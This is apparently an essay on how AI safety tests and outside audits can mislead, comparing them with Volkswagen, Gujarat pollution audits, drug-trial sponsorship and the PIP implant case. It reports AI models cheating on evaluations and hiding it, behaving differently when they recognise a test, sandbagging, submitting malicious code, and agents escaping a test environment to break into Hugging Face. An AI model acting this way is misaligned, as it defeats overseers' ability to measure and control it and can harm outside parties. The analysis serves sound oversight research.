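The Brier score has two parts, the first of which measures how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, while another is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence. The first part is zero for both, but the second is 0.24 for the weaker model and 0.09 for the stronger one. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. Calibration error, which uses only the first part, had a correlation of 0.20.

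A high correlation makes a rising score poor evidence of special work on safety. The benchmark still has value, because people are better off with a model that repeats fewer misconceptions, whatever the cause. The last row of the table covers tests of dangerous knowledge, which are supposed to track ability, and the more capable models scored as more hazardous. A company could truthfully have reported better scores for ethics, truthfulness and helpfulness while its models also became more useful to someone planning an attack.

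These figures describe models that were current in 2024. Later work found that a test can also measure the wrong thing when the model cheats. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 tasks from a cybersecurity benchmark and audited every run. Without any instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved only 26.1% of the tasks legitimately, so cheating accounted for 37.1% of the passes. The strictest warning reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. One earlier audit of the same benchmark had found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and another had found it in 3.4% of successful runs.

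In this case the error makes models look more dangerous than they are, at least in their ability to hack. A developer that used the raw pass rate might tighten its safeguards too early, which is safer than tightening them too late. But the error also hides differences between models, because cheating inflated some scores as much as fivefold.

### Reporting the best result

Scores vary by chance, so a developer that runs a test several times and publishes only the best result will make its model look better than it is. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed that developers could do this on Chatbot Arena, a popular website that ranks AI models. Visitors type a question and vote on which of two anonymous models answered it better, and the site converts the votes into ratings.

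The site had an unstated policy that let some companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta, all shortly before it released Llama 4, ten from Google, and none from academic laboratories. They could not see the private scores, so they ran their own experiment by submitting two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

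The bias follows from simple probability. If β₁ to βₙ are the measured ratings of n equally good versions, then whenever chance affects the ratings,

expected value of the highest of β₁, …, βₙ > expected value of any one of them

A developer could get a dangerous model through a noisy safety test by retesting it and reporting only the best result. If the test catches the model 80% of the time, with independent errors each time, the chance of at least one pass in n tries is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. That is 20% for one try, 67% for five and 89% for ten. The published pass would be a real result, but readers who saw only that pass could not tell how many failures came before it.

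Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, and the study offers no evidence that anyone has selected safety results in this way. McCaslin and colleagues say only that similar concerns might arise for safety tests in future. Several of the study's researchers, including Singh, disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The study's researchers accept that private testing has legitimate uses, since developers usually finish with several candidate versions and have to choose one. They mainly recommend publishing every score, including those of unreleased versions.

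### What an average hides

Some harms depend on how often a model goes wrong over many uses, which an average from single tries can hide. Kelly and colleagues at Google built a test of 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in groups of four that need the same skill, and each model answered every question six times.

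Their strictest measure is the chance that a model gets all four questions right on four tries each, or 16 answers in a row. If a model answered a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all correct is

C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways of choosing four things from c. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the score for the group. A single slip costs a lot. A model with six correct answers on three questions and five on the fourth has an average of 23 out of 24, or 96%. Its score for the group is 5 ÷ 15, or 33%.

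| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than seven points on the first measure and by more than 29 on the second. Some of that gap comes from refusals, which count as failures. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

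The test probably makes models look less reliable than they are in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed. Human volunteers also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly, and nobody measured whether they could answer correctly 16 times in a row. Most of the models' wrong answers involved misreading pictures, which has little to do with weapons or cyberattacks.

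A safeguard that stops most individual attempts can still fail against a persistent attacker, who needs to get past it only once. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by a security company, puts the chance that a single attempt gets past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against biological misuse at 2.9%. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 of them would have about a 77% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.971⁵⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and a developer may notice and block a persistent attacker. Still, a reader who saw that the safeguards stopped 97% of attempts could easily underestimate the risk.

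When a test measures dangerous abilities, accuracy on a single try understates what a person can obtain, because someone who wants a working answer to a harmful question can ask again until the model gives one. In Kelly and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was right 68.7% of the time on a single try, but got at least one of four tries right 83.6% of the time. A developer that compares only the single-try figure with its capability threshold may conclude that the model is safely below the threshold.

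### Products that recognise the test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test. The cars ran their full pollution controls during the test and reduced them on the road, where they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but they did not show how much the cars polluted in normal use. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the gap by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. McCaslin and colleagues list the case among their warnings for AI developers.

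AI models can also recognise tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Needham and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They asked models how likely each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts was to be a test. The material came from 61 collections, some from tests and some from real use. The score was the chance that a model would rate a random test as more likely to be a test than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

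Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to deceive testers, whereas AI developers do not usually design a model to recognise tests. The ability can emerge from general training, since a model that is good at inferring context from text will also detect when a situation looks artificial. The difference in intent matters for blame, but a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will still look safer than it is. Stelling and colleagues mention a more serious possibility called sandbagging, in which a model conceals a dangerous ability.

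Evidence on whether models behave differently because they recognise a test is harder to interpret than evidence on whether they recognise it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined the question in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), after Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test. In replays of the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. This counts against the idea that the model attacked only because it thought nothing was at stake. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so the lower attack rate may mean that they behave better or that they are better at recognising the scenario.

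The remedy for cars was to measure them on the road. The nearest equivalent for AI is to monitor models in real use and compare their behaviour with the test results. That works for common failures, but it would reveal a rare and catastrophic failure only after it had happened.

### Harms outside the frameworks

Frontier safety frameworks concentrate on catastrophic risks, so a model can meet every threshold in one and still harm vulnerable users. Even a well-designed weapons test, for example, doesn't measure whether a teenager comes to depend on a chatbot for company. Weidinger and colleagues cite reports of chatbots behaving inappropriately with users and fostering unhealthy emotional reliance. Such harm may develop over months of personal conversation, and a test that scores answers to separate questions will miss it. By December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI examined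 how people and models interact, and fewer than 10% considered the wider context. Those figures are three years old and cover the whole research field, not just the frameworks.

Even a familiar harm such as misinformation is hard to measure by testing the model alone. Weidinger and colleagues point out that testers can check an answer's accuracy by reading it, but need studies of people to find out who believes it and studies of wider systems to find out how it spreads.

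Other industries have extended their tests to people they first overlooked. Car safety work focused first on drivers' mistakes, then on protecting occupants, and later, in Europe, on protecting pedestrians and cyclists. In the United States, a government database of medical device faults revealed failures that affected some racial groups more than others, which led to new guidelines on who should take part in trials. In both cases, evidence of harm in actual use led to the broader tests. Gathering such evidence for AI means collecting reports from users after release.

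Some tests cover harms outside developers' frameworks. Gray Swan measures sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and dark patterns (designs that manipulate people). Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% on sycophancy and 30.7% on dark patterns. But a developer whose framework leaves these harms out has not promised to do anything about a bad score.

### Tests that bring bad news

Defenders of AI testing can reply that tests designed only to reassure would not keep producing results that embarrass the companies that depend on them. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. In August 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) described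 a UK evaluation in which agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) took unauthorised actions online.

Test results also differ sharply from one model to another. Gray Swan gave agents from 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and recorded how often they cheated. In December 2026 its tracker showed rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). These differences give customers a reason to choose one agent over another for unsupervised work, which a test that every model passed would not do.

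But differing results do not prove that a test measures the right thing. The smoking machine also gave some brands high ratings and others low ones. Ren and colleagues' question applies here too, since a cheating rate might partly reflect general ability if weaker models cheat because they cannot finish the task honestly. Among seven models that took both tests, those that made fewer mistakes on Kelly and colleagues' easy questions also tended to cheat less, with a rank correlation of about 0.79. Seven models are too few to settle whether ability explains the difference, and a low cheating rate is welcome whatever its cause. But it would be premature to credit the whole difference to the developers' safety work.

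There is better evidence that the cheating these tests count can harm outsiders. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

Bad test results deserve more trust than good ones. Weak elicitation, selective reporting and evaluation awareness all tend to make a dangerous model look safe, so a bad result probably reflects a real problem. These distortions can't easily explain a cheating rate of 62.8%, but a rate of 0.8% could come from a model that rarely cheats or from one that cheats less when it recognises the scenario.

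## Testers chosen and paid by the seller

The Tobacco Institute's laboratory belonged to the companies whose cigarettes it tested. Most industries instead hire a separate firm with its own name, staff and accreditation. The work then counts as third-party testing, but the seller usually still picks the firm, pays its fee and decides whether to hire it again. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, wrote that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

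### How payment changes a result

A seller can get a lenient result without asking anyone to lie. Suppose ten honest laboratories read a vague standard differently, and only one would pass a doubtful product. If the seller asks around before hiring one, it will hire that laboratory. The laboratory reports what it believes, and a reader of the certificate never learns about the other nine. Strict laboratories also lose customers over time, so a market can become more lenient even if no laboratory changes how it reads the standard.

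Repeat business adds to the pressure, because a tester who reports a fault still earns this year's fee but may lose all later ones. The loss is greater if the client is large. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues connect the accounting failures at Enron and Wirecard with auditors that drew most of their revenue from a few big clients. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed most where the company-paid agency probably had the most business at stake. They also cite psychological research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot remain impartial even if they want to.

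The seller often controls the data as well. *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006) examined the protocols of 44 drug trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. Under 22 of the protocols, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the published articles mentioned these restrictions.

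A sponsor that controls publication can mislead readers even if every trial is sound. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared journal articles with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which receives trial results whether or not a journal publishes them. The FDA had judged 38 of 74 antidepressant trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only three were published as the FDA had judged them. As a result, 94% of the published trials looked positive, although the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive.

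### The Gujarat experiment

Researchers struggle to measure how much payment distorts testing because they rarely know the true result. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution themselves and compared their readings with the auditors' reports.

Gujarat's High Court set up the state's audit system in 1996, after ordinary inspections had failed to control industrial pollution. Plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit by an auditor they choose and pay. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the smoke and waste water, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. The court added safeguards, including technical qualifications for auditors, recertification every two years, and a limit of three consecutive years with the same client. The regulator can also decertify auditors who file false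 reports.

Despite these safeguards, regulators, auditors and plant owners all told the researchers that the information in the reports was unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Some auditors presumably reported readings they never took.

The experiment covered all 473 plants that were eligible for audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half at random for a reformed system, which ran for two years, and left the rest under the old rules. The reform had four parts:

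- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the average cost of the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later and without warning.
- In the second year pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

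Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise measurements at a sample of plants under the old rules. Across all pollutants, about 44% of these readings were over the legal limit, but the auditors had reported violations in only about 16% of theirs. For particles in boiler smoke, the colleges found a violation rate of 59%, while the auditors had reported 7%. The auditors had reported 73% of their particle readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range that contained only 19% of the colleges' readings. A result just under the limit satisfies the rules and is less likely to attract attention than an implausibly low one.

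| | Old rules | Reformed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Particle readings that auditors placed just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that the colleges found there | 19% | 14% |

Under the reformed rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass, though they still put too many readings just below the limit. Fifteen of the 34 audit firms active in the second year worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported more violations at plants under the reformed rules, so the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest firms.

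About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at all the plants they could reach. Average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower, a measure based on how widely readings varied between plants. Water pollution fell by 0.30, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. For organic waste in water, one standard deviation was about 200 mg per litre at plants that discharged without further treatment, so a fall of 0.30 in that pollutant would be about 60 mg per litre, twice the limit of 30.

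Most of this improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Gujarat's regulator saves its harshest penalties for extreme cases, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% where it exceeded ten times the limit. The estimated average fall also depends partly on a few very high readings at plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings shrank it from 0.21 to 0.11.

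The reformed plants were all subject to all four parts of the reform, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution at these plants had been drifting down, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, with no such jump under the old rules. This suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers had not assigned its timing at random. Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the results, because doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it, and the reform raised the average fee by only 21,000.

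Duflo and colleagues argue that random assignment, higher fees and checks on auditors' work support one another. Without checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and change nothing. If auditors were checked but not randomly assigned, they would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment with too low a fee would not cover the cost of the measurements.

The experiment is strong evidence that incentives can corrupt an audit, but it covered one state for two years. The engineering colleges might have begun to collude with auditors if the scheme had lasted longer. The researchers also raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the experiment did not test whether plants would accept a levy to fund auditors they could not choose.

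### Who pays for drug trials

Medicine has no experiment like Gujarat's, because nobody assigns sponsors to drug trials at random. The best evidence compares trials funded by companies with trials funded by other bodies. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review of 75 such papers for the Cochrane Collaboration, reports the differences as risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 means an outcome was 27% more common in industry-sponsored studies, so if 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a treatment, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

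| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results favour the treatment's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Results on harms favour the treatment | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Overall conclusions favour the treatment | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Low risk of bias from inadequate blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |

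The figure for harms is too uncertain to show a difference. The other results suggest that sponsored studies more often favour the product and more often draw written conclusions that go beyond their data.

Lundh and colleagues concluded that standard checks for bias could not explain the industry effect. Sponsored studies did at least as well as the others on those checks. They were no worse at randomising patients, concealing the allocation, retaining patients or avoiding selective reporting of outcomes. They were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who received which treatment.

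The bias may lie in choices that such checks hardly cover, such as which rival drug to test against, at what dose and with which outcome. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly with one another. In 90% of the company-sponsored trials, the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies simply fund trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work, because the three drugs in the title can't all be better than one another. Doses, entry criteria and ways of reporting the results could each bias a comparison without any false data.

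### Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories

Some testers invented data. In the early 1970s Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, near Chicago, was among the largest toxicology laboratories in the United States. Manufacturers sent it drugs, pesticides and other chemicals to test on animals, and regulators relied on its reports.

In 1976 Adrian Gross, a pathologist at the FDA, noticed oddities in the laboratory's rat study of naproxen, an anti-inflammatory drug. Investigators then uncovered years of misconduct. In one room, which staff called "the Swamp", a faulty watering system soaked the cages, and many rats died and decomposed before anyone could examine them. Staff replaced dead animals with new ones without recording it, and reported tests that nobody had carried out. The US Environmental Protection Agency later found that about three-quarters of the key pesticide studies it reviewed were invalid.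 In 1983 a federal jury convicted three former officials of the laboratory. One had come from Monsanto, a client of the laboratory, and later went back.

The fraud lasted partly because the people best placed to detect it had little reason to look. Manufacturers wanted a report that would satisfy the regulator, and the laboratory supplied one. The regulators read the finished reports but rarely visited the animal rooms.

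The FDA responded by issuing its Good Laboratory Practice rules in 1978, which took effect in 1979. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development adopted an international version in 1981. The rules require each study to have a written protocol and a named director who is responsible for it. A quality assurance unit, separate from the staff doing the study, inspects the work. The laboratory must keep its raw data and specimens so that government inspectors can trace a reported figure back to an individual animal, which means that someone who swapped a dead rat for a live one would now have to falsify many records.

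But the rules govern how a laboratory carries out and records a study. They don't cover whether the sponsor chose the right species, dose or outcome, whether the conclusions follow from the data, or whether anyone publishes the results. They also still let the manufacturer choose and pay the laboratory.

Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009) made this objection in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices as a Criterion for Selecting Data*, using the case of bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics that can mimic the hormone oestrogen. They argued that regulators had given too much weight to a few industry-funded studies that followed Good Laboratory Practice rules and found little harm, and too little to many academic studies that reported effects. Some industry-funded research had used a strain of rat that responds weakly to oestrogen, so a laboratory could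 follow every rule and still miss the effect. Regulators had some reason for their preference, since academic studies are often smaller and keep less complete records, and good records make fraud harder.

### Who tests frontier AI models

Outside testers of AI models include two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which test models under agreements with developers. METR and Apollo Research are private organisations that specialise in testing whether models have dangerous abilities and whether they deceive or resist their developers. METR is a nonprofit funded mainly by donations. It has said that it does not charge developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits.

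Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside testing of AI models as of December 2025. Most evaluators could only send a model questions and read its answers, as an ordinary customer could. A few had early access or could see more, such as the model's written reasoning. They typically worked under confidential contracts, and developers could heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that used private information. Some developers used outside evaluators without naming them. Evaluators usually tested a system only once, even though companies change their systems often.

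An evaluator that takes no fee from developers, such as one funded by donations, can still come under pressure because it needs access to their models. Developers take part voluntarily, so an evaluator that embarrasses one may not be invited to test its next model. An auditor in Gujarat depended on repeat business in a similar way. Brundage and colleagues list dependence on companies' goodwill, for access and sometimes for funding, as a possible conflict of interest.

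The system has still produced useful and unwelcome findings. The two government bodies found safety problems before release, which developers then fixed. The UK institute also published an account of the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. In November 2026 METR reported on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up the development of new models, and the report alarmed many people in the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Evaluators known for honesty risk their reputation if they shade their results. But outsiders see only the findings that evaluators could make and publish, so these cases cannot show how often pressure has prevented other findings.

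### The dismissals at OpenAI

Testers need to talk to a company's staff to find what the company has missed. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised doubts about how freely testers and staff can talk. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts of the dispute.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It gave no details, but said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

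The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that the company explained nothing further. In a letter, the three said Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the three also said that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement within the company, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

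The public evidence does not show who is right. A company has good reasons to protect confidential information, including details that could help an attacker, and it may be unable to discuss its staff in public. But its other employees don't have the full facts either. Some may conclude that they could lose their jobs for talking to an outside evaluator, and the evaluator would have no way to know what they were withholding.

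### Assessors inside the company

The promise in the letter dated from September 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic said it would give independent evaluators access from within the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, explains that such arrangements are appealing because much of the risk depends on how a developer uses and governs its models internally, which an evaluator testing a finished product cannot observe. GovAI recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months, and clear ways to escalate disagreements.

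Later that month OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors. One gives the company time to fix problems before the findings are published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Software companies commonly ask for the same, since publishing an unfixed weakness may help attackers. The delay also means readers may first hear of a problem when the company can already announce a fix.

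On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, whose terms differ: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, sets out the terms of the work in unusual detail. Transluce staff will spend six weeks, from early December, examining OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. They can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read those models' raw reasoning. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant them further access. It can also ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the report, and Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside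 the company.

In exchange, Transluce keeps editorial control and can reveal what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. The public, unlike readers of the Danish drug trials, will therefore learn where the evidence is incomplete. An unredacted version of its report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But Transluce can share its findings about an unreleased model only with that committee.

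Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models work against attempts to align or control them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Apollo's published terms allow OpenAI to request the removal of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

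METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks more like contract work than independent assessment. But he also points to a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests some independence.

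The access is narrower than Altman's promise implied. Transluce calls it "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. A worried employee who is not on an approved list can't speak to Apollo's team in confidence, because the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This restriction matters more after the October dismissals.

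OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to talk to people who are not on the list. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, was glad that OpenAI had let credible evaluators in without being forced to, but he did not think the pilot met Altman's promise.

### Four levels of assurance

These differences make it hard to know how much reassurance an outside assessment offers. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level describes how deeply an auditor has looked and what they could still have missed.

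| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, in several versions, and some internal documents | Undisclosed systems, sophisticated abilities, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | One or more systems in greater depth, test logs, safety records and staff interviews | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
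| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, decisions and relevant internal messages | Very sophisticated deception or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Evasion methods that no one has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1 the auditor mostly trusts the company's statements. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. At AAL-3 the auditor may investigate any area of concern. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and should satisfy a reader who assumes the company is trying to cheat. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible in January 2026.

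An auditor who examines a company at several levels of depth can still make what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which a sound finding about one part gives a false impression of the rest. For example, an auditor might test the flagship product thoroughly but never examine an internal model with fewer safeguards. A small change to a filter or a tool can also make last month's finding out of date. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company and to expire when conditions change.

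The level labels could help readers avoid mistaking a lax test for a strict one, as people did in the invented market of 1,000 products. Transluce's six-week assessment seems closer to AAL-1 in length and access. Apollo's four-month assessment, which included access to training records and some staff, has several features of AAL-2, though it was too narrow to be a review of the whole company.

The proposal is less demanding about who pays. It asks for disclosure of financial ties at every level, and at AAL-2 it also asks for cooling-off periods and auditors with varied sources of income. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for standard contract terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable one. But the proposal requires the money to come from someone other than the developer only at AAL-3. Gujarat's auditors gave false readings in simple one-day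 visits, so there is no obvious reason to reserve independent payment for the deepest audits.

The proposal's contributors also have an interest in the outcome, since more auditing could mean more work for all of them. They include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions, a descendant of the fire underwriters' laboratory. They are worth consulting because of their expertise, and they suggest creating a body that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

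### How much of Gujarat's reform AI auditing has adopted

AI auditing has partly adopted one element of the Gujarat reform, which was to separate the tester's income from the client. It has also gone beyond the experiment by publicly disclosing the tester's working conditions.

| Gujarat reform | Position in AI auditing, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | Not adopted. OpenAI chose its four assessors and approves Transluce's staff. |
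| Fixed fee from a central pool | Partly adopted. Governments fund two testers and Transluce takes no fee, but there is no common pool. |
| Random rechecks of the auditor's readings | Not adopted as a routine. |
| Bonus for measured accuracy | Not adopted. |

Random assignment would be harder to use in frontier AI than it was in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants, dozens of similar audit firms and a fixed list of pollutants. Frontier AI has a few developers and a few evaluators with different skills, and a new evaluator needs time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments or rotation for such complex work. A regulator or a common fund could also pick the evaluator from a short list of qualified ones, which would at least take the choice away from the developer.

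Rechecks might be easier in AI. A factory's smoke can change in the ten days between two visits, whereas a second team could run the same test on an identical copy of a model. The two results would still differ somewhat by chance, and the developer would have to store the exact version and give the second team access to it. An accuracy bonus would require these rechecks, because without them nobody could tell which evaluator had been accurate.

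Accurate reports may change little if no one acts on them, as happened at the Gujarat plants that were only slightly over the limit. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a committee of the foundation linked to the company Transluce is assessing.

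## What a certificate covers and what people take it to mean

Even when an independent, well-paid certifier does honest work, readers can get a false impression if they misunderstand what it examined. A certifier of bicycle helmets can drop finished helmets onto an anvil and measure the shock that gets through. It can watch the factory mould the foam to check whether the helmets come out alike. Or it can read the company's procedures for buying materials, training staff and handling complaints, and sample the records to see whether employees follow them.

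| What the certifier examines | What a pass supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The samples met the standard on the day of the test | Later batches, and hazards outside the standard |
| Production process | The factory makes the product in the same way each time | The design, which the factory may reproduce perfectly |
| Management system | The company has suitable procedures and seemed to follow them | The product, which the certifier may never have tested |

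All three can be useful. A crash test on ten helmets is weak evidence about the ten-thousandth, so buyers of mass-produced goods also need assurance about the factory and the people running it. But a parent buying a helmet mainly wants to know whether it will protect a child's head, and tends to take any certificate as assurance that it will.

ISO has separate rules for bodies that certify products and bodies that certify management systems. The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), written by specialists from universities, technology firms and auditing companies, warns that people often mistake a management-system certificate for a product certificate. A breast implant scandal showed how serious the consequences of this mistake can be.

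### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants around the world until 2010. European law required an outside certifier, known as a notified body, to assess such products before sale. PIP asked TÜV Rheinland, a large German certification company, to do this.

*Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, sets out what TÜV examined. In October 1997 TÜV approved PIP's quality system for designing, making and checking its implants, and renewed that approval three times. In 2004, after the European Union moved breast implants into its highest-risk class, TÜV also examined PIP's design file and certified the design. The file specified a silicone gel from an American supplier, NuSil.

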